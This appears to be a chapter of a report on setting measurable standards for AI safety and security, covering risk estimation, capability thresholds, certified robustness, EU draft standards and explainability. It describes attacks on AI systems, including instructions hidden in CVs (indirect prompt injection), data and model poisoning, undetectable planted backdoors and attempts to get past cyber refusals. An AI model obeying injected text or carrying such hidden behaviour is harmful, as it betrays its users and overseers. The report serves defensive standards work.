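Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

For the strictest level of IEC 61508, the rule gives 300 million hours of failure-free testing, or about 34,000 years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5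 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A large commercial fleet can drive 275 million miles much sooner, but this exposes the public to the cars before the test is complete.

Chatbots are far cheaper to test. The government institutes' joint exercise in ten languages ran more than 130,000 prompts, over four times as many as a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 requires. But that limit may be too loose for a popular service, because it would allow 1,000 failures a day if the service received 10 million relevant requests daily. Tighter limits require more trials, and so do scoring errors. If the language model that scores the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the tester needs twice as many trials.

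The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the test leaves out, and the system fails on half of them. It could pass all 30,000 trials and then fail on one real request in 200, which is fifty times the limit. Attackers make this worse because they look for those requests. Test cases can also be too similar to one another. For example, 30,000 prompts made by rewording 300 originals may provide little more evidence than 300 trials, which could only show that the failure rate is below 1%.

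Estimating risk from tests also assumes that the system stays the same. A relay sold next year should be like the one the laboratory tested, but developers update AI models and connect them to new tools, and strictly speaking each change resets the count to zero. Even an unchanged model can perform differently depending on how much text it is allowed to process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a simulated attack on a company network, in which models did up to 59% better when testers let them process 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models work in, instead of 10 million. A test with a small token budget may therefore be a poor guide to what a patient or wealthy user could do.

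### Guarding AI with conventional technology

Functional-safety engineers can avoid much of this problem by not relying on the AI's failure rate. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI working inside the safety function, engineers using AI to design the safety function, and a conventional safety function guarding equipment that AI controls.

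Engineers can still use established failure-rate calculations if a conventional safety device guards against the AI system's errors. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a laser scanner cuts the motor if anything comes within a metre. The failure target then applies to the scanner and brake, so nobody needs to know how often the network steers badly. This works only if stopping is safe and a simple device can measure the danger, such as by distance, speed or temperature. A car on a motorway can't always stop safely, and no scanner can detect an AI system manipulating people.

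AI inside the safety function is harder to deal with. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered part 1 of TS 22440, which will contain the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3, on examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers the same three arrangements and how security threats can affect safety. Even the finished series will be only a Technical Specification, a sign that experts still consider the subject unsettled.

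In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, and on ISO 21448, which deals with harm that occurs even though no part has broken, for instance because a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The specification requires a carmaker to derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that its data suit the conditions in which the car will drive, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it gives no general failure rate for AI.

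A carmaker can restrict a car to certain roads and weather so that tests resemble real use more closely, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable way to limit what people will ask it.

### Estimating risk for frontier models

Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, collected the open problems at each stage of risk management for frontier models. They sorted the problems by whether experts disagree about the science, frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what experts already agree on. This helps standards committees because a failure to apply agreed methods doesn't call for more science. Ziosi and colleagues classify the inconsistent use of acceptance criteria as such a failure, and the question of how to make risk models comprehensive as a scientific disagreement.

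Many developers depart from established practice by estimating marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6, even though each one meets the criterion. The aviation limit doesn't drift this way because it is an absolute figure.

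It is also unclear how to add up different risks. A developer might estimate the risk from cyberattacks in dollars and the risk from biological weapons in deaths, but have only a verbal judgement of the risk of discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on how to combine these, or on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to estimate systemic risks, but it leaves the form open. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, an estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of probabilities paired with a range of losses in euros, or a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high". Companies must also add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A company that estimates a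 1% chance of harm, and thinks it could be wrong by a factor of five, can plan for 5%, but it is hard to say what margin to put around "unlikely". Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out.

Guidance on who should manage the risk is more developed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for dividing the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Ziosi and colleagues found no comparably specific guidance on how to present the risk estimates.

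### Two attempts to put figures on cyber risk

Several teams have produced estimates anyway, mostly for cyberattacks, where much of the harm has a price. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one kind of attack. In each, they multiplied four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

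Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Build a model of each, including the stages an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate the harm without AI from crime data, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help an attacker.
5. Ask experts how the four quantities would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
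6. Combine the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's range.

One scenario is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt and steal a small company's data and demand payment. Without AI, the most likely values are 10 criminal groups and 200 attempts per group each year. An attack has nine stages, from getting into the network to encrypting the files. The most likely chance of success at each stage is between 50% and 90%, which makes the chance of completing all nine about 6%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 130 successful attacks a year. This is a rough check, since Murray and colleagues combined whole distributions rather than the most likely values.

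Because the estimates are multiplied together, even modest help from AI could matter. If it raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 80% and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75%, the number of successful attacks would double. Mistakes in the estimates multiply too. Murray and colleagues estimate 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group, which gives a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

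The estimates of AI's effect are weaker still. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted assessed only the ransomware scenario. Language models simulated experts for the other scenarios. On ransomware, which both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than the simulated experts', by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduced the risk, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to unrealistically narrow ranges. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their risk models are more useful for locating disagreements, because a critic can reject one input and see how much the result changes.

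Anterola and colleagues next compared an estimate with a limit. They took a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided it among kinds of attack. They then assumed how far a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would increase the number of attacks and, for some attackers, the chance of success. On these assumptions, public access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, well above the $1 billion in damage at which laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic. To stay below that limit, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

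Their result changes with the assumptions as follows:

| Assumption | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels half the extra harm from low-skilled attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels all of it | $18.3 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |

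Anterola and colleagues conclude that public access would exceed $1 billion across this whole range of costs. But in every row, AI's effect before any defence is about 14% of the cost of all cybercrime, a figure that comes from their own illustrative inputs. The limit is also very low for a yearly total. As they acknowledge, the state laws refer to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. On this measure, a tool would exceed $1 billion if it raised the world's cybercrime costs by just 0.2%, as ordinary email probably does.

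For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too weak to support any figure. Most existing tests measure what a model knows, but much of the difficulty lies in physical work and practical skill, for which there are no accepted AI tests.

A committee could therefore standardise the form of these models sooner than their results. It could require a developer to state its scenarios, the harm it assumes without AI, and the source and uncertainty range of each input. Outsiders could then see whether a low estimate came from evidence or from an optimistic guess.

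### Why companies use capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

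On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. According to *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections.

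The case shows why developers like thresholds. OpenAI could collect all this evidence before release without knowing how many attackers there are, whom they would target or what the damage would cost. A risk estimate would have needed all three, and Murray and colleagues found that much of the relevant data isn't public. The threshold also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

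But a threshold cannot show whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no probability of such harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one past this layer. Monitoring and restricted access might still stop the attacker, but OpenAI's figures don't show how often. Murray and colleagues make the same objection to capability thresholds in general, arguing that without an estimate of the risk, nobody can calculate how much a safeguard reduces it.

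Thresholds also differ between companies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to capability. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs but crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic's February 2026 policy did not set one for cyber.

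Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which enhanced safeguards would become mandatory once a model's completion rate on this simulation was distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget fixed in advance. They want testers to use the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. However, the method they chose puts the lower end above zero after a single success, which would be enough to trigger the safeguards.

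Ten failed runs prove little either. By the exact version of the rule of three, a model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to 26%, although Anterola and colleagues list such models as below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs, all of them failures. A committee could fix both problems by requiring more runs and a stated minimum rate, which would create a usable standard for when to apply safeguards but not a limit on risk.

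### The research a risk limit would need

Researchers need incident data that include how often people use a system as well as how often it causes harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives the share of each type of harm in the OECD's records of AI incidents reported in the media between January 2020 and August 2026. These shares partly reflect what journalists notice, and researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them without the number of uses. Developers have much of that information but publish little of it.

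Real use could provide evidence quickly. A system with a million relevant uses a day passes 30,000 in less than an hour, and all of them are real cases. But failures can be hard to notice, since a person who receives bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Researchers could check a random sample of uses in detail, with protections for privacy, and use it to estimate the total number of failures.

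Researchers also need to check risk models against real events. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model implies a number of successful attacks per year, which could be compared with insurance claims and police records. Researchers would have to publish the forecast first, so that nobody could adjust the model to fit the data. A model that failed to predict common attacks would deserve little trust on rare ones. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the model could predict an unprecedented disaster.

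Where there are no data, researchers have to ask experts, and a large panel doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected 272 experts' judgements of the severity of different risks, but describes the results as a summary of belief rather than real-world frequencies. Researchers could test experts' calibration by adding questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported next quarter. If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers will fall inside the ranges they were 90% sure of. Murray and colleagues could check only whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, and some hardly did. Even if all nine experts had agreed, they could all have been wrong.

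The effects of safeguards are probably the easiest of these to measure, because testers can switch a safeguard off and repeat the same attack. Anterola and colleagues want independent audits of how often false identities pass a company's checks, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how easily attackers can take over accounts or steal the model itself. Auditors would need to test the safeguards together as well as separately, because the same attack may defeat more than one. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, 1% get through when they fail independently, but 10% get through when the same attacks defeat both. Only the first result would meet the 1.5% target in Anterola and colleagues' calculation.

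## Whether robustness and security can be given a pass mark

Anyone who sets a limit for an AI safeguard has to allow for attackers who adapt. A safeguard that stops 98.5% of attacks this month may stop far fewer next month, because attackers notice what failed and try something else. The failure rates used in functional safety are of little help here, because they describe faults such as worn brakes and power surges, which don't change in response to a safeguard.

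Some older security standards set a pass mark by fixing the strength of the attacker and leaving the method of attack open. UL, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-30 if skilled testers with common tools can't open its door in 30 minutes of work. Under ISO/IEC 15408, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, laboratories judge how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. A product fails if an attacker of the stated strength can succeed.

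### Weaknesses that AI adds

Much of AI security is ordinary computer security. The CV-screening tool runs on servers, staff log in to it with passwords, and a thief could copy its files without knowing any machine learning. NIST noted in 2024 that many traditional cybersecurity practices "apply naturally" to AI systems. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), a review by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that general information-security standards could partly reduce many of the risks if firms had guidance on applying them to AI. These standards are mature, but new laws keep creating work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general, needs its own standards, and the European Commission announced the first in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

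Other weaknesses exist because models learn from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of such attacks, classify them by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They cite altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and made stop signs look like speed limit signs to a computer. For the CV tool, the main weaknesses would look like this:

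| Weakness | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Manipulates data that the model learns from or looks up | Someone plants false hiring records |
| Poisoned model | Manipulates the model or a ready-made component | A downloaded component contains a hidden behaviour |
| Manipulated input | Supplies an input that causes a mistake | An applicant's CV contains instructions to the model |
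| Leakage | Extracts information about the training data or the model | An outsider learns whether a particular person once applied |

Generative systems add misuse, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the catalogue partly to give future standards a common vocabulary. They did not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on how a system is used.

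### What a mathematical guarantee looks like

The best candidate for a pass mark is a proof that changing an input by less than a specified small amount cannot alter the model's answer. Such a proof holds however skilled the attacker is.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the best-known way of producing such proofs for large image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method replaces a single verdict with a vote:

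1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the model to classify the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times and take the most common class as the answer.
4. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence bound, *a*, for the winner's true share and an upper bound, *b*, for the runner-up's.
5. Calculate the radius within which the winner cannot change.

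The position paper *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the formula for the last step:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5, and the two shares at 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

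The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is a flat boundary between the images that the model assigns to the winning class and all the others, with the attacker pushing the original straight towards it. If 90% of the cloud lies on the winning side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original. A smaller push leaves more than half of the cloud on the winning side, so the vote does not change.

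The radius limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. An ordinary colour test image, 224 pixels square, has about 150,000 values. If an attacker spread a total change of 0.64 evenly across them, each value would move by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps a screen can show. A sticker 50 pixels square that changed each value it covered by 0.3 would make a total change of about 26, which is about 40 times the radius, so this certificate wouldn't protect a stop sign against stickers.

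Larger radii are hard to certify. With σ at 0.5, if 200 noisy copies all vote the same way, the tester can be 95% confident that the winner's share exceeds 98.5%, which gives a radius of about 1.09. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is about 1.72, so fifty times as many copies increase the radius by less than 60%. Adding more noise also widens the radius for a given vote, but it makes images harder to recognise, so the vote becomes less decisive.

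#### Results since 2019

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a guarantee at a given radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This was a strong result for such a large task, but on the other 51% of images the model was either wrong or unable to rule out an invisible change that would alter its answer. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

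Most recent work refines randomized smoothing. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses uneven noise, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the amount of noise vary between images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up the calculation. These improvements are useful, but the guarantee still covers only small changes to an input.

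A committee could turn certified accuracy into an outcome standard now. It could require, for example, 70% at a radius of 0.5, with the vote at 99.9% confidence, and an outside laboratory could check the result. As in face recognition, the choice of formula could reverse the verdict. Some researchers summarise performance by the average radius, but with exact vote shares, a useless model that gave every image the same label would have an infinite radius on the images where that label was correct, and so an infinite average. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* cites a paper called *Average certified radius is a poor metric for randomized smoothing*.

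Even with a good formula, a certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same. If the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, smoothing can certify the mistake, and a driver has no correct label to check the answer against. The position paper warns that users may expect more security from a "guaranteed" model than the mathematics supports.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 standardises

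With formal methods, a program proves a property directly from the network's equations, without taking votes, so there is no sampling error. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use these methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An engineer defines a range of inputs, such as every version of an image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.1. A program then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout that range.

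Suppose a tiny model has two inputs, *x* and *y*. It scores "stop" as 2*x* and "go" as *x* + *y*, and the higher score wins. The engineer wants a guarantee for *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. A simple program works out the range of each score separately:

- "stop" lies between 0.8 and 1.2
- "go" lies between 0.5 and 0.9

The ranges overlap, so the program can't certify the model. A better program subtracts one score from the other first. The difference is *x* − *y*, which is always at least 0.1, so "stop" always has the higher score.

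Both programs are correct, but only the second finds the proof. Real networks have millions of connections, and their programs often rely on approximations. A pass mark for formal proofs would therefore have to accept a valid proof from any program, and a model could fail simply because its provider used a weak program.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps engineers select, apply and manage these methods. Like TS 4213, it sets no pass mark, so engineers decide how wide the range must be and how many inputs must pass.

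### Guarantees against the other attacks

Mathematical guarantees also exist for poisoned data and for leakage, but in different units. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method that splits the training data into separate slices, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 250 models classify an email, 150 as spam and 100 as not spam. Each false item an attacker inserts can corrupt only one slice, so it can change only one vote. After 24 insertions the count is at worst 126 to 124, so the verdict is certain to stay the same. A buyer could understand a guarantee against 24 false items, but training 250 models on small slices costs money and usually reduces accuracy. For a model trained on much of the internet, a guarantee against 24 false pages would mean very little.

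Differential privacy is the standard guarantee against leakage. It limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, to a factor of *e*^ε, where the developer chooses the number ε. Suppose an attacker starts with an even chance of guessing whether somebody's CV was in the training data. If ε is 1, the attacker's confidence can rise to 73% at most. If ε is 8, it can rise above 99.9%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection in the worst case. Developers typically obtain a smaller ε by adding more noise, which reduces accuracy. A committee could set a maximum for ε, but it couldn't work out from mathematics alone how much accuracy to give up for an applicant's privacy.

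Poisoned models are the hardest to set a pass mark for. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. Outcome tests therefore can't offer a general guarantee against poisoning. It is better to set process requirements, such as requiring a provider to record where each component came from, verify its digital signature and limit who may change it. These are ordinary cybersecurity practices that auditors already know how to check.

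### Why these guarantees say little about chatbots

A small change to an image usually doesn't change its meaning, so it makes sense to set a limit on pixel changes. In text, adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and mean the same, so no simple measure of distance separates harmless edits from harmful ones. Trying every edit is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are about 20 billion billion ways to replace three words of a 500-word CV.

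Smoothing also needs a short list of possible answers to vote on, but a chatbot writes paragraphs, and two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Agents add another difficulty because they read web pages, emails and documents written by others. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in such material. The attacker can write an entire page, so a guarantee against small changes doesn't cover this attack.

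Guarantees carry over better when a language model does a narrow job. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to a language model that classifies network traffic. The method fits because the model's inputs include numerical measurements and its output is a class. In a consistency check, the share of correct verdicts that survived attack exceeded the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points.

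The two figures have different denominators, so the gap between them is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a detector judges 800 of 1,000 connections correctly and an attack overturns 80 of those verdicts. Its robustness on correct verdicts is 90%, but only 72% of all its verdicts are still right. Certified accuracy is measured over all verdicts. The researchers also prepared the attacks against a different, simpler model, so attacks designed for the tested model might have succeeded more often. They present the experiment as a check on the guarantee, not a replacement for it.

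In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues also proposed a method with a guarantee for filters that screen requests to a chatbot. The filter checks each request repeatedly, removing more words from the end each time, and refuses the request if it flags any version. If the filter recognises a dangerous request, an attacker then can't disguise it by adding a few words at the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original. But the repeated checks increase false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject about 19% of harmless requests if it checked 21 versions of each and its errors were independent. The versions are similar, so the true figure would be lower. The guarantee also doesn't cover dangerous requests that an attacker rephrases.

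### The European draft on cybersecurity

JTC 21 had to write a security standard for all high-risk systems, including those for which no guarantee exists. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the text of prEN 18282, supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. The Commission's original request, which BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems* reproduces, was broader because it also mentioned attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure.

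The core of the draft is a grid. It covers five threats: poisoned data, poisoned models, manipulated inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each threat, separate clauses deal with five kinds of measure. Applied to false hiring records in the CV tool, with invented examples, the measures might be:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Let only named staff add hiring records |
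| Detect | Watch for sudden changes in the records or in the tool's recommendations |
| Respond | Stop using new records while somebody investigates |
| Resolve | Remove the false records and retrain the model |
| Control | Have recruiters review rejections, so that an unnoticed attack does less harm |

The grid makes it hard for a provider to rely on prevention alone. But the draft covers generative AI in much less detail, with one undivided clause of about a page, compared with eleven pages for the five threats. Although the definitions cover direct and indirect prompt injection, the provider of a CV tool built on a language model would find the least detail on one of the attacks the tool was most likely to face.

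A separate clause of the draft covers testing. It addresses when in a system's life to test, and includes tests for poisoning, manipulated inputs, leakage and exploitation of the model, as well as red-teaming and combined attacks. For manipulated inputs, it addresses which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what the attacker is assumed to know. The draft comes closest to the safe rating on this last item, because a provider that tested only against outsiders who knew nothing about the model would at least have to consider insiders.

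#### Numbers or justifications

The scope promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The Commission's request on cybersecurity did not use that phrase, so the people who proposed the standard seem to have set themselves the harder task. Several features of the draft suggest that these criteria are mostly not numbers:

- The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate limits on five threats.
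- An adversarial example is an input with a "small" change that causes "significantly different" behaviour, and the definition puts no figure on either.
- The probability of an attack may be a subjective judgement in words.
- The draft has no normative references, meaning other documents that a user must apply in order to comply. A provider therefore doesn't have to use ISO/IEC 24029-2 or any other standard test.

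The draft also allows exceptions. It accepts as a principle that security techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. A provider that can't reasonably use a given technique may substitute another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Another principle is that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The draft has no risk management system of its own, so its risks go into the provider's overall process, where prEN 18228 lets the provider decide what is acceptable. For most systems, then, a pass will probably depend on whether the provider's justification convinces an assessor.

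This exception is defensible. If JTC 21 had required a certified radius from everyone, makers of image classifiers could have complied, but makers of chatbots would have had to measure something irrelevant. However, the exception allows the most leeway where the techniques are weakest, and attackers would choose those systems. The draft would be stronger if it required providers that use the exception to report how long testers attacked the substitute measure, what access they had and how often they succeeded.

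One note in the definitions, which describes cybersecurity risk in terms of harm to an organisation, also deserves a comment from national bodies. The wording comes from ISO's information-security vocabulary, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 centred on the same idea. The problem is smaller this time because the draft also defines risk in the AI Act's sense and its introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. But a provider could read the note as permission to count its own losses and overlook the applicant's. Lithuania's public enquiry closed on 14 July, according to the Lithuanian standards body's *prEN 18282* page, and those in other countries have probably closed too, so any correction now probably depends on comments already made.

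### Other security documents

Three other projects cover much of the same ground, and none of them sets a level of resistance to attack:

| Document | What it offers | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI systems and responses to them | Nothing formally, because it contains no requirements |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements for AI security | Whether a firm has taken the required measures |
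| NIST control overlays | Existing security controls adapted to AI | Whether an organisation has put the chosen controls in place |

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a 16-page standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to the end of its life. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it applies to systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, and is meant for suppliers, integrators and operators. The AI Standards Hub explains that ETSI developed it from a technical specification published earlier in 2025, along with a report on how to apply it. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee, called the result a "rigorous foundation". That is fair for a list of good practice, but a firm could follow every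 principle and still have a model that an attacker can quickly defeat.

NIST proposed its overlays in August 2025. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, and gives instructions for using them in a particular setting. The proposal covered five settings, including generative AI assistants, single agents and teams of agents. One existing control is least privilege, which means giving each user only the access a task requires. An overlay could explain how to apply it to an agent that reads email. Organisations that already use the catalogue would have little new to learn, which makes the overlays the most practical way to apply ordinary security controls to AI.

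The documents agree on the main threats, but their lists partly share a source, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the lists are complete. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide by volunteers at a software-security foundation, claims to have shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, the draft standard for the EU AI Act. prEN 18282 also takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090. If OWASP's contributors overlooked a threat, the committees could easily have overlooked it too. However, anyone can read and correct the guide, unlike a committee's working drafts.

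### The research a security limit would need

Committees first need agreed attacker models, which state an attacker's goal, knowledge, access, time and money. Vassilev and colleagues supply most of the vocabulary, but no standard yet uses it to define a few fixed levels like the ratings for safes. The lowest level might be a member of the public with an ordinary account and one day. A higher one might be a team of specialists with a copy of the model and three months. A provider could then claim resistance to a named level, and a hospital or an employer could decide which level it needed. To set the levels, researchers would have to study real incidents to find out what the attackers knew and how long they took.

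Tests also have to adapt to the defence, because defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks designed to beat them. Running a list of known attacks is still worthwhile, since a system that fails them is insecure, but passing is only weak evidence of security. The useful measurement is how much effort testers need to break the defence for the first time when they know what it is and can change their approach.

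Several laboratories could test whether that measurement is repeatable by attacking the same system with the same budget and comparing their times. If the best team took two hours and the others took two hundred, the result would reflect differences between the teams more than the security of the system. Ten failures by independent teams would prove as little as the ten failed runs of the network attack, so a standard would need either many attempts or a modest claim.

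AI systems can now do some of this attacking, which makes repeated tests cheaper but also makes ratings go out of date. $1,000 buys a more capable AI attacker every few months, whereas thirty minutes with a drill is much the same test from one decade to the next. A rating for an AI system should therefore list the attack tools used and carry an expiry date. Researchers could work out how long a rating should last by attacking the same unchanged system every quarter and recording how quickly the cost of a successful attack falls.

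Guarantees for language models will probably have to cover what a system can do, since nobody knows how to prove much about what it will write. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues offer a guarantee of this kind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system works out its steps from the user's request alone and treats everything it reads afterwards as data, so text on a web page can't add a new step. The approach resembles the laser scanner on the warehouse robot, because the guarantee comes from conventional software around the model. This design also limits what the agent can do, and researchers need to measure how many useful tasks it can no longer complete.

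The part of the CV tool that reads applications could be limited to filling in a fixed form, with fields such as qualifications and years of experience. A committee could require this design, and an assessor could verify it by inspecting the software. Instructions in a CV could then never make the tool send an email or open another applicant's file. They might still cause the model to write "ten years" for an applicant who has two, and the provider would have to test for that.

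## Whether explanations can be checked

If hidden instructions made the CV tool credit an applicant with ten years' experience instead of two, the provider would want to know which words in the CV caused the mistake. The tool could easily give a reason, but the provider would need a way to check whether it was the real one. In 2019, NIST described the ability to understand and analyse AI systems' decisions as "limited". Explainability has since progressed less than the other subjects NIST called formative, and it was still in the bottom tier in 2024.

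### Useful explanations and true ones

An explanation can help a person decide what to do, or it can give a true account of what the model computed. Researchers call a true account "faithful". Suppose the CV tool rejects a woman because of a career gap:

| Explanation | Faithful? | Useful to her? |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in 2023 lowered your score by 12 points | Yes | Yes, she can challenge it |
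| A printout of the model's millions of internal values | Yes | No |
| You lack a licence that the job requires (true, but the tool never considered licences) | No | Yes, she can get the licence |
| Other candidates were a closer match | No | No |

The explanation about the licence would cause the most trouble for a standard, because applicants would rate it highly in a survey while the penalty for career gaps stayed hidden.

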